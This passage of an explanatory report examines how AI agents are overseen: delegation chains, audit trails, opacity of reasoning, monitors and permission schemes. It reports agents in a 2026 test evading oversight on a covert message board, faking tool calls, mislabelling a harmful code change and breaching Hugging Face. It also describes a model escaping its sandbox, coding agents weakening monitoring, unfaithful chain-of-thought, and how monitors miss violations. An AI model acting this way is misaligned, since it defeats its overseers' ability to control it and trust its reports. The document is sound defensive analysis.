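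A subagent can also do damage without taking any suspicious action. Suppose the subagent that handles correspondence reads a fraudulent email and reports, "The supplier has confirmed its new bank account." Its action history shows that it opened an email, which is its job. The harm comes from the false report, which the orchestrator may pass to the payment subagent as fact. A separate program scans what agents read for attempts to hijack them, but a plain false statement may not look like one. Anthropic gives no separate error rates for the two handover checks, so it is hard to say how much protection either adds.

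### The confused deputy

The late fee went through because the payment subagent used its own authority to do what someone else wanted. Norm Hardy described the same problem in 1988. A compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write to a protected folder because it kept usage statistics there. Users could choose where the compiler saved some of its output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same folder and which the user had no permission to change. The compiler did have permission, so it overwrote the company's billing records.

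Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy. It had authority from two sources, the system and the user, and couldn't keep track of which one it was using for which task. He favoured making the requester supply the authority along with the request. A user who can't write to the billing file has no authority to supply, so the compiler's attempt to write to it fails.

The payment subagent is in a similar position when the correspondence subagent asks it to resend a payment to a new account. Neither the correspondence subagent nor the supplier whose email prompted the request has authority to make the payment. If the payment subagent acts on its own authority, it becomes the supplier's deputy. Limiting it to authority that arrives with the request would prevent the payment.

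This leads to a rule called attenuated authority, under which a subagent never holds more authority than its delegator. The subagent may do only what the orchestrator may do, and the orchestrator may do only what the manager may order. For example, the orchestrator might issue a permit to pay one invoice, to the account in the supplier record, up to the invoice amount and before midnight. The harness would enforce the permit regardless of the instruction.

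With such permits, payment of the late fee fails as long as the manager's request covers only invoices in the ledger, because the orchestrator never received authority to pay a fee and so cannot pass it on. But someone has to turn "settle the account" into precise limits at the start. If the company lets the orchestrator pay that supplier anything up to 5,000, a permit for 600 is a valid narrowing of that authority.

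Spending limits need extra care because separate limits add up. An orchestrator with a limit of 5,000 has to divide it among its subagents instead of giving each of them 5,000.

Attenuation also can't help when the delegator itself acts on false information. If an email leads the orchestrator to treat a false invoice as genuine, and the orchestrator is authorized to pay invoices, it will delegate valid authority for a payment the company should never make.

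### Two agents that break one rule together

Banks keep an information barrier between staff who advise on pending deals and staff who trade, because a trader who knew about a deal could profit from it unfairly. Kaptein and colleagues imagine an AI agent on each side. The advisory agent reads confidential data about a deal, as its work requires, and then delegates a task to the trading agent. If the trading agent's reply contains information connected with the deal, the advisory agent holds material from both sides of the barrier, even though each agent stayed within its own permissions.

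Strict attenuation would stop this exchange, since the advisory agent has no access to trading files and so cannot pass any on. It would also stop the trading agent from answering harmless questions that draw on those files. Kaptein and colleagues propose a more selective policy. A shared record lists which agents have opened data from which side, and the policy blocks an agent that has opened one side's data from any action involving the other. The agents can then work together until one of them opens a confidential file.

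Even a blocked exchange may leak information. If the trading agent sees a question about one company's shares before the policy blocks it, the question could suggest that a deal is coming.

A related problem arises when a subagent returns its work. In Kaptein and colleagues' scheme for grading what an agent has read, an outside email scored 0.1 after the agent read a price list and 0.8 after it read customer records. An orchestrator might read only the price list and ask a subagent to summarise the customer records. If the policy counts only what the orchestrator opened, an email containing that summary still scores 0.1. An orchestrator could unintentionally get around any such policy by delegating its reading to subagents.

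Kaptein and colleagues would therefore pass at least the highest sensitivity rating and any barrier markings back to the orchestrator. The email then scores 0.8 again. But an orchestrator with many subagents would soon inherit a high rating from one of them, and the policy might then hold up most of its outside messages, including those that used nothing sensitive. They leave open how much else to pass back and whether a subagent's violations should count against the orchestrator. The scheme also covers only one organisation, so it can't be used to learn what another company's subagent has read.

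### No single decision to record

An auditor who later investigates the late fee will look for the decision to pay it. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, argues that a delegation chain may contain no such decision. He contrasts such a chain with a fraud filter that gives a transaction a risk score of 0.72 and lets it pass because the threshold for review is 0.75. If the transaction turns out to be fraudulent, an auditor can look up the score, the threshold and the rule, and ask which was wrong.

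In the late fee example, the orchestrator decided that settling the account included paying charges, and the payment subagent decided how to carry out its instruction, so neither made the whole decision. Solozobov describes the result as a branching graph of smaller decisions, with the evidence spread across the agents' separate logs. An ordinary log shows what happened, but not why an agent was allowed to do it. The reasons may exist only in a subagent's context, which the system discards when the task ends.

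He rates four kinds of system on six types of evidence, such as the context of a decision, its logic, its thresholds and any human override. Without extra logging, a rule-based system produces five of the six, a system that mixes rules and machine learning produces three, and a learned model with human review produces one. Agentic systems produce none, though he considers two of the six partly recoverable.

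The zero is less dramatic than it sounds. Solozobov made the ratings himself and did not test them on real systems. They apply only to systems in which an orchestrator delegates to several agents, and a system gets full credit only for evidence that it produces by design. Some of the ratings would improve if harnesses linked every handover automatically.

That is roughly the remedy he proposes. Each agent would record the task it received, the limits on it, the parts it delegated and what it returned. Shared reference numbers would connect the entries. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, also call for an auditable chain with one entry for each handoff between agents. For the late fee, such a record would show the manager's request, the supplier's email and then the orchestrator's instruction, so the auditor could see where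 the fee was added.

Solozobov expects this to make four of the six types of evidence partly recoverable, but only if every agent cooperates. A company cannot make an outside supplier's model record its reasons. If nobody can reconstruct the chain, the blame may fall on the clerk because the clerk is the nearest person. Solozobov calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", a term borrowed from Madeleine Elish.

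### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that were supposed to work alone began delegating to each other. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of them on ExploitGym, a test of cybersecurity skills. Some of the tasks were impossible because of a mistake, and the agents assigned to them looked for other ways to get a passing score. One agent began leaving messages in a shared service for installing software, where other agents found them.

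METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to study what followed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on this unsanctioned message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

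The agents organised themselves much as an orchestrator and its subagents would. One of them acted as a coordinator, though no person had given it authority to assign work. It sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of them to other agents. METR picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had at some point received work that started with this coordinator.

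METR suggests that agents may have taken these messages for instructions. One researcher pointed out that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain it, but testing this was outside the investigation's scope.

But confusion about authority can't fully explain why agents joined the attack. They recognised that it was outside their assigned task and joined because they thought it would help the group. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, over 90% joined quickly. A label reading "this message comes from another agent" might not have changed much.

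The incident also fits poorly with principal-agent theory's assumption that agents act in their own interest. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer.

METR had delegation problems of its own when it investigated the incident. Its investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most extremely long, so they gave much of the reading to AI agents, which often managed subagents. One agent missed a large amount of data, and the investigators did not notice for some time. An AI reviewer also described how an agent in the incident had submitted a harmful code change under a harmless description, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR asked a second AI reviewer, which said the first might have made the behaviour sound too serious, partly because the other agents on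 the board had approved the change, though those agents had no authority.

### What a record of single actions would have shown

Many of the individual actions were plainly dangerous. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company later ran its automated reviewer on some of the runs and found that it would have flagged many of these actions. OpenAI had left this reviewer and other safeguards out of the test, in part to measure what the models could do without them. The company doesn't report what share of the dangerous actions the reviewer flagged, or how many harmless ones. Still, the attack needed many harmful steps, so checking each one would probably have disrupted it.

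The first message board dates from May, when an agent that needed a missing file left a note reading "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The agents built the board with credentials OpenAI had given them for installing software, without exploiting any flaw. A reviewer would have seen only an agent using a service it was allowed to use. Many workloads shared the same credentials, so the reviewer could not have told from the credentials alone which agent had written a note.

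The table compares what a reviewer could learn from an agent's actions one at a time with what only a wider record would reveal.

| What happened | What the single actions would show | What a reviewer would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Agents shared a file | Hundreds or thousands of small entries | The other fragments, in order |
| An agent took on an assignment | It read a message and began different work | The chain back to whoever assigned it |
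| An agent sacrificed its own task | It broke something it needed | The recruiter's request |
| An agent faked a tool call | An ordinary command with a false result | The earlier steps that set up the fake |

Faked tool calls are the most awkward case because they make the record unreliable. METR found them in about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases it noticed involved small experiments, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people. METR could not rule out subtler cases.

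On 27 June, OpenAI staff responding to an alert found that agents in an ExploitGym run were using the software service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the service offline and removed the shared credentials from new work. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had a new board, with messages hidden in folder names. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response had not known that the earlier board existed or understood why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed warning signs and failed to act on them.

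So better records of the handovers would not have been enough. Someone would also have had to treat communication between supposedly separate agents as a reason to stop the test, even when the message looked harmless.

### Finding an agent's owner

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and that OpenAI said five days later that its own models were behind it. The link became clear when OpenAI found credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced during its investigation.

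*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains why such a search is slow. The victim sees what the agent does, but not the account behind it. The company that hosts the model has logs tied to accounts, but can't tell which of its many sessions caused the harm. Investigators can match the agent's actions to an account by hand, as they did here, but Chocron and colleagues doubt this will work when incidents become common.

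Chocron and colleagues propose placing a distinctive marker, such as an unusual reference code, in something the agent will read. The marker then appears in the model company's logs, and an authorised body can ask the company to search a short period of those logs for it. They report near-perfect detection when the operator isn't trying to hide. An operator who is trying to hide could filter out odd codes, so for those cases they use features of the content that the agent needs for its task, such as a particular combination of topic and tone.

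The method works only if the agent is still active and reads what the investigators plant. It also needs the model company to keep logs and cooperate, and it doesn't cover agents whose operators run the model on their own computers.

A successful search identifies an account, but several agents may stand between that account and the person who ordered the action. If the accounts-payable system floods a supplier with payment queries, the supplier could include a marker in its reply, and a narrow search of the logs for that marker could identify the company. The company would still need its own record of the handovers to find out whether the manager asked for the queries, the orchestrator initiated them, or another supplier's email triggered them.

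## Opacity: actions whose reasons cannot be checked

Suppose the company traces the flood of payment queries to its orchestrator and finds that no manager asked for them. The company knows which agent sent the queries, but not why. Opacity means that a reviewer cannot establish why a system acted as it did.

Opacity defeats action-level oversight if a reviewer needs to know an AI agent's reason for an action in order to judge it, and that reason is unavailable. Whether the reason is unavailable depends on what "opacity" means, and people use the word for four different problems.

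### Four problems with one name

The most literal problem is that nobody can read a model's inner workings. A model turns text into long lists of numbers and calculates with them, and the numbers carry no labels. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, studied how a hint from an authority changes a model's answers to factual questions. The effect was visible in the answers, but seven analyses of the internal calculations failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind it. (One may still exist, as they point out.)

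Many models write text before they answer or act, usually called a chain of thought. It reads like an account of the model's reasons, but it may leave out what drove the action. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on health questions in which the testers' intervention shifted the model's answers, but the written reasoning gave grounds that looked independent of the intervention.

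Sometimes the record is missing or too long to use. When the UK AI Security Institute tested Astra on long simulated cyber tasks, it found that up to 80% of the reasoning summaries OpenAI supplies to users were missing. METR's investigators of the Hugging Face incident had far more transcript than they could read.

Finally, the developer may know more than it discloses. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) chose five indicators of how well outsiders can monitor a model through its reasoning, and checked whether Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind report them. No developer reported all five, though each indicator was reported by at least one of them. Developers have some legitimate reasons to withhold the full reasoning, since competitors could train models on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information.

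These problems need different solutions. A company can keep better records, and a contract or law can require a developer to disclose more. Neither would make the model's inner workings readable or its written reasoning accurate.

### What written reasoning leaves out

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued that overseers could read a model's chain of thought for signs that it intended to misbehave. They warned that this would miss some misbehaviour, and that later changes to models might make the method less effective.

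In April 2025, Anthropic researchers tested whether two models would mention the hints they used to answer test questions, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases in which it used one, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models often wrote false justifications for these answers instead of mentioning the hints.

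Developers have since replaced both models, and the percentages count only explicit mentions. Exame also reports a July 2026 paper by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being explicitly mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed the mention test counted as faithful by other measures, meaning that they reflect how the model reached its answer.

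Davies and Bearman describe three ways a model's written reasoning can be unfaithful. The model may settle on an answer and then write a justification for it. It may need to write text to reach the answer, even though the text doesn't describe the calculation. Or its choice of words may encode information that an ordinary reader would not notice. No single test detects all three, and no leading developer publishes a full set of tests.

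### GPT-6 Astra and the trend in 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI reported in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* that models were poor at following instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. OpenAI found this reassuring because a model that can't control its reasoning text probably can't disguise it.

Six months later, this reassurance was much weaker. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, it said the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In reasoning of similar length, Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol. When testers told Astra to evade monitors, it sometimes succeeded, though OpenAI also found it less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall.

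OpenAI measures monitorability by giving a second model, the monitor, the agent's reasoning, its actions or both, and checking how well it detects what the agent did. When the monitor saw only the reasoning, it did worse on Astra than on Sol at most reasoning lengths, mainly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing, so the text often lacked the evidence the monitor needed. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote more, but it remained in two of the tests. When the monitor saw only the actions and final answers, it did better on Astra, partly because Astra's answers more often mentioned what had influenced them.

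Astra may write out less of its reasoning because it needs to write less to solve a problem. The UK AI Security Institute tested how hard a maths problem each model could solve without any written reasoning, measuring difficulty by how long the problem would take a person. Astra had a 50% success rate on problems that would take a person 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

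Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a "looped" design, which lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Several safety experts told Fortune they were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other developers might extend the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the design.

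Google DeepMind also describes its Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its past models, though it still finds the reasoning legible and informative. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up, although OpenAI calls the two measures behind this conclusion imperfect. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, written for the UK institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

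In 2026, most models still write legible reasoning that often contains useful evidence, so the reasons for their actions are not entirely unavailable. But a reviewer usually can't confirm that the written reason is the real one, and this reasoning is becoming less informative.

### Judging an action without its reason

Contrary to the other premise, a reviewer can judge many ordinary actions without knowing the reason for them. Claude Code's classifier, for example, checks tool calls against the user's messages without access to the agent's explanations.

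Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might attempt something dangerous: it may be overeager, misjudge what the action affects, have been hijacked by hostile text, or be pursuing a goal of its own. Blocking the action is the right response in every case, so the classifier doesn't have to identify the reason. For example, an agent might read a file containing an instruction to send the project's passwords to a web address "for validation". The classifier isn't shown the file, but it can still detect that the agent is about to send secrets outside and that the user did not ask for this.

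When Anthropic also gave the classifier the agent's messages and the results of tool calls, the classifier became worse at detecting actions that overstepped the user's request. When Anthropic removed the user's messages and left only the tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest oversteps but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. Information about the user's intention mattered most, and the agent's explanation could not replace it. As designed, the classifier still misses about one overstep in six.

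Exame describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute that also suggests explanations can mislead a reviewer. In a simulated security exercise, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records in which the older GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. The reviewer missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI doesn't report how many records were compared or why the reviewer got worse. The institute warns that models from the same family may share blind spots.

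OpenAI's own tests on Astra and Sol gave the opposite result, with reviewers who could read the reasoning doing substantially better than those who saw only actions. This is partly because some of the tests require reviewers to judge whether a particular influence changed the model's answer, and that takes evidence about the model's reasons. A reviewer can often decide whether an agent may delete a folder without such evidence.

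Reviewers can misjudge an action even when they can see the reasoning behind it. Li and colleagues asked a jury of three models to grade other models' analyses of security flaws in code. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. For one of the models under review, it gave exactly the right grade 42% of the time, while always choosing the most common grade would have been right 53% of the time. Across three of the models under review, the jury marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

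Anthropic treats its classifier and reading the model's written reasoning as complementary. The classifier can block a harmful action even if the model has concealed its reasons, and someone who reads the reasoning may notice a harmful intention behind actions that look innocent. How well action-level oversight works depends on how often a reviewer cannot tell from the action and the surrounding documents whether the action is harmful.

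### A payment and a change of credit terms

Suppose an opaque system proposes to pay a supplier 4,200. The clerk compares the proposal with the invoice, the purchase order and the account in the supplier record. If everything matches and the invoice is unpaid, the company owes the money and the clerk is right to approve the payment, even if the system picked the invoice at random. The payment date is a partial exception, because the system could delay payments to suppliers who have complained to a regulator.

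The company also buys a system that sets credit terms for its customers, meaning how long they have to pay and how much they may owe. The system cuts one customer's time to pay from 60 days to 30, and gives "increased risk of late payment" as its reason. The clerk understands exactly what the change does and can reverse it with one click, but there is no document where the clerk can look up the right number of days.

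Whether the change is acceptable depends on the reason for it. A shorter term is ordinary caution if the system chose it because the customer has paid late three times, but if the system was reacting to the customer's complaint about a faulty delivery, the company is punishing the customer. The clerk can look up the late payments, but finding them doesn't show that they caused the change, because the system may have left five other customers with the same record on 60 days.

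The outcome won't show soon, if ever, whether the change was a good one. If the customer starts paying on time, the shorter term may have worked, or the customer may have been about to improve anyway. If the customer moves to a competitor next year, perhaps nobody will connect the loss with the change. A clerk who approves such changes every week gets little feedback to learn from.

| | Paying an invoice | Changing credit terms |
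|---|---|---|
| What the clerk can check it against | The invoice, the purchase order and the supplier record | The customer's payment history, which doesn't fix the right term |
| Whether the system's purpose matters | Hardly, except for the date | Yes |
| When a mistake shows | Often within days, when the accounts don't match | After months, or never |

The change of credit terms shows when the premise holds. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. Some legal rules also depend on whether a user can review the basis of a system's advice.

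The company could make credit decisions easier to check by adopting a rule, such as allowing a shorter term only after two late payments within a year. The clerk could then check every change against the ledger without knowing the system's reasons. But the company would lose the benefit of whatever else the system can detect, and that benefit may be why it bought the system. The system could also apply the rule to some customers and not to others, which the clerk would not notice by checking one change at a time.

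### What logs record

The usual remedy for opacity is better records. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposed three measures when agents were much less capable than now.

An *agent identifier* is a label on an agent's outputs that tells others they are dealing with an AI agent, and possibly which one. A bank could require one on every payment request. The label could link to an "agent card" that lists the underlying model, the agent's tools and permissions, and the people responsible for it. If an agent took part in a fraud, a regulator could use the card to find the company running it and ask the company to shut the agent down.

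In *real-time monitoring*, software checks an agent's activity as it happens and flags or blocks problems. The software can combine information about several agents and pause a large transaction until the user confirms it. Nobody has to store the activity, which helps with privacy, but the software can detect only problems that are recognisable at the time.

*Activity logs* store an agent's inputs and outputs for investigators to examine after an incident. The company running the agent and the provider of each tool can keep separate logs. Because some harms appear late, the logs may have to outlast the agent. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that detailed logs cost more to keep and analyse, and can amount to surveillance of the people who use the agents. People who run a downloaded model on their own computers may keep no logs.

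OpenAI has since adopted forms of logging and real-time monitoring, including exportable logs for Codex. In October 2026, it described an expanded monitoring system for its most capable models. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, small classifiers first check the model's internal activity for warning patterns. A reviewer model then reads the agent's recent reasoning and tool use. If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent reconstructs the sequence of events from the available transcripts. OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the classifiers did not flag, to find cases they missed.

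Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident through this system. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their closed-off environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI built the expanded system after the incident, so the replay was an easier test than a new kind of attack would be. The system also detected a real breach in September within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

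Identifiers would have been useful in the same incident, because Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing whose agents had carried it out. But an attacker who controls an agent has a strong incentive to remove its identifier.

### Why a complete log may not explain

Chan and colleagues distinguish visibility from explainability in a footnote. They use "visibility" to mean information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used. Explainability means being able to understand why a system produced a particular output, which none of their measures guarantees.

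Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes an October case in which two agents weakened OpenAI's safety monitoring while doing ordinary engineering work. OpenAI could reconstruct what each agent did and had its written reasoning, but acknowledged that it had no "satisfying explanation". To find one, it plans to compare paired test cases, rerun the agents from the same point and examine their internal activity.

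The credit system would leave the company with a similar gap even if the log were complete. Suppose the system read 400 documents before it shortened the customer's term. The log would list all 400, along with the sentence about late payments, but it wouldn't show which documents affected the decision. When several agents share the work, there may be no single decision to look up.

To find the cause, the company could rerun the decision 400 times, leaving out a different document each time. If two documents were each enough to cause the decision alone, none of these reruns would reveal them, and the company would have 79,800 pairs to try. It would also have to repeat each run several times, because the system might make different decisions from the same documents.

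## What can be reviewed instead of single actions

The company may never find out which of the 400 documents led its credit system to shorten a customer's term. But besides judging each decision by itself, it can review five other things that come before an action, surround it or follow from it.

- *The plan*: a written description of the steps the agent intends to take, which a person approves before the first step takes effect.
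- *The trajectory*: the ordered steps so far and their results, which a reviewer judges together while the agent is still working.
- *The permissions*: the set of actions the harness will carry out for the agent, which the organisation fixes before the task begins.
- *The boundary*: the point at which an action leaves the institution or becomes irreversible, where it goes ahead only with independent evidence that certain facts hold.
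- *The outcome*: the state of affairs when the work is finished, which a reviewer compares with the original request and repairs if necessary.

### Whether an approved plan binds the agent

Plan review suits human reviewers. They read one document instead of hundreds of requests, which makes it easier to stay attentive, and they can judge the steps together and refuse the plan before any step is carried out. This only helps if the agent then follows the plan.

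Passi and Singh report in *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society, that plans often change as agents carry them out. They did fieldwork in a computational biology lab where biologists and computer scientists test whether agents such as Claude Code and Codex can do ordinary lab work properly. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The lab expected it to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies, but the agent used one fly to represent the whole group. A scientist who had approved the expected plan would have approved a sound method that the agent didn't use.

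Passi and Singh divide oversight into steering before the work, monitoring during it and auditing afterwards, and they found problems with all three. Steering includes revising the plan and setting limits for the agent. The lab's team disagreed about how much of the scientific method to write into the instructions. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with sparse instructions, but detailed ones made the run more expensive. The supervisor also worried that detailed instructions would give away the solution, so that success would be weak evidence of the agent's ability. A company may also find that a plan that settles every detail takes almost as long to write as the work takes to do.

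A program can check a plan against a written policy. In *SOCpilot* (2026), models proposed responses to security incidents, and models from different providers broke the same policy at different rates. A fixed set of rules then removed steps that lacked the required approval, and violations fell to nearly zero. This drop is unsurprising, because the violations counted were steps that lacked that approval. The result also concerns proposed plans, so it doesn't show whether an agent would follow the corrected plan.

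In practice, a plan binds the agent only as far as someone has turned it into permissions that the harness can enforce, and that requires a precise plan. If the clerk approves a list of payments that gives each payee, account, amount and date, the harness can refuse any payment that isn't on the list, including one with a wrong account number. But an invoice that arrives on the tenth isn't on the list, so the agent has to go back to the clerk. A broader plan, such as "Pay the March invoices", avoids that interruption but rules out few payments.

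### Judging the trajectory as it unfolds

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains why the company stopped relying on checks of single actions for a model it tried out internally, which could work alone for very long periods. Earlier models gave up when their closed-off environment blocked them, but this one often kept trying. In one case, it had instructions to post its results only in Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it spent an hour finding a way out of the environment and then posted them on a public website. In another, it got past a security check through a series of steps that could each look acceptable alone.

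OpenAI paused access to the model in response and built a monitor that reads the whole trajectory as it grows. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who then decides whether to continue.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions and that those they missed were all of low severity. It gives no catch rate or false-alarm rate. The model doesn't behave identically each time, so a replay may not reproduce the original misbehaviour. One of the missed actions was a command to stop every process the model could stop on its machine. The command timed out before it took effect, so the low severity rating may be partly due to luck.

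OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access. But it had also trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs, so the monitor may be only part of the reason.

Few studies compare trajectory-level checks with step-level ones. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) had monitors judge written reasoning either one step at a time or as a whole. It reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on sound cases and on flawed ones, so guessing scores 0.5.

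| | One step at a time | The whole record |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.614 | 0.637 |
| Flawed cases missed | 42.2% | 38.3% |
| Exact fault located | 19.6% | 26.1% |

Reviewing the whole record gave slightly better results, but the two methods weren't tested on equal terms. The step-by-step monitors could not see later steps or the conclusion, and a single alarm at any step flagged the whole record.

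False alarms accumulate as a run gets longer. Anthropic's two-part classifier blocked 0.4% of ordinary calls. If its errors were independent, a harmless run of 200 calls would have a 55% chance of at least one false block (1 − 0.996²⁰⁰). False alarms matter most if each one pauses the session until a person responds.

Action-level oversight doesn't have to assume locality, because a check can use the whole trajectory so far to decide on each action. For *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model that judges a proposed action together with the user's request and all earlier steps and results. When it guarded an agent in two test environments, it cut the average rate of successful attacks by 77.3%, while the agent's success at its ordinary tasks fell by 2.8 percentage points.

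The guard model StepGuard correctly judged 83.0% of completed trajectories and 84.8% of single steps, though the figures come from different benchmarks and can't be compared directly. Other guard models were much more uneven. AgentDoG scored 74.1% on trajectories and 52.5% on steps, while TS-Guard scored 71.5% and 84.0%. A monitor that audits finished runs well may therefore not be good at judging actions before they happen.

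Checking simple rules about the order or number of tool calls takes fewer resources than having a model judge the calls, but refusals create extra work. In *AgentLTL* (2026), models repeated a call refused under such a rule in fewer than 1.1% of cases. The warnings and retries still added about six tool calls with one model and ten with another.

Human monitors face a harder task. In another of the lab's projects, an agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. The lead researcher checked a plot in which the left and right legs should alternate. If the agent confused two ways of numbering video frames, every label would shift by one frame, but the code would run without errors and the plot could still look plausible. Passi and Singh draw a lesson about live monitoring from this, but the evidence is indirect because the team examined its runs afterwards.

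Trajectory monitoring also takes computing power and time. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing used to run the models it covers. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. Staff must then pause the activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes. An hour may be fast enough for a training run that lasts for weeks, but a payment could leave the account well within that hour. The harness would have to hold each payment until the monitor had reviewed the trajectory up to that point.

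### What permissions can decide in advance

Permissions apply to every action and don't depend on anyone watching closely while the agent works. If the payment form is the agent's only route to the bank, every payment has to go through it and can be checked there. A general tool that also reaches the bank would let payments bypass the form.

Permissions are less useful for judging whether an agent has the authority to act. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) points out that access to a shared calendar doesn't imply authority to cancel another person's meeting. Permissions also don't solve the locality problem by themselves, since permission to pay any amount below 1,000 allowed all twelve instalments of 900.

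A permission can also depend on current records. For example, the harness might refuse to pay an invoice already marked as paid in the ledger. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) turned a benchmark's written policy into rules of this kind. The rules eliminated every violation identifiable from the system's records and never blocked a step in the benchmark's model solutions. They could not catch a permitted action with the wrong details or purpose.

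How much such rules help depends on the agent. The agent did something the rules could catch in 3% of runs with the small model Qwen3.5-9B and in 24% with the much larger Qwen3-235B, so choosing the larger model would not have made the rules unnecessary.

### Evidence at the point of action

Many failures of action-level oversight come from missing facts, so one defence of the method is to supply those facts. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) bases this defence on how institutions control powerful people. The argument has four premises.

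1. Institutions leave doctors, judges and financial officers free to deliberate, and control them through requirements at the point of action.
2. Whether a consequential action is right often depends on a fact about the world, such as whether two drugs interact, and the agent's own activity doesn't reveal that fact.
3. Independent authorities can vouch for such facts in a form the agent can't forge.
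4. A fixed rule can decide from those facts whether the action may go ahead.

A system can require a verified patient record, a drug interaction check that found no problems and a valid licence before an agent prescribes a controlled drug. If these requirements hold, nobody needs to read the agent's reasoning or follow its steps, even if the agent is opaque and its plan is long.

Under this scheme, the accounts-payable agent would have no power to make payments. It would send a control program a request to pay an invoice, and the program would return a random identifier and a list of the required evidence. The agent would then collect confirmation of the order from the purchasing system, of the delivery from the warehouse and of the bank account from the supplier record. Each source would sign its statement together with the identifier and an expiry time, so the agent could not alter the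 statement or reuse it for another payment. The control program would check the signatures and release the money only if every statement was present and the facts satisfied the rule.

This check would have stopped several of the earlier mistakes. The account number in the March note would not have matched the supplier record, and the late fee of 600 had no purchase order. The check also wouldn't depend on a clerk who has already approved hundreds of forms that week.

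Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, offer some support for the second premise. They built cases in which an action looks valid and is what the user wants, but breaks company policy because of a fact the agent can't see. Their checker simulates each action's effect on a map of the organisation's people, files and other records before allowing or blocking it. It reached 93.0% accuracy, which they present as what is possible under favourable conditions. A real company's records may be incomplete or out of date.

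The first premise describes only part of what institutions do. Doctors need years of training before they may prescribe anything, and auditors examine a company's accounts for the whole year. Even the licence in Salfeld-Nebgen's own example is permission an authority grants a person in advance. The risk of losing that licence also gives a doctor, unlike an AI agent, a reason not to exploit gaps in the rules.

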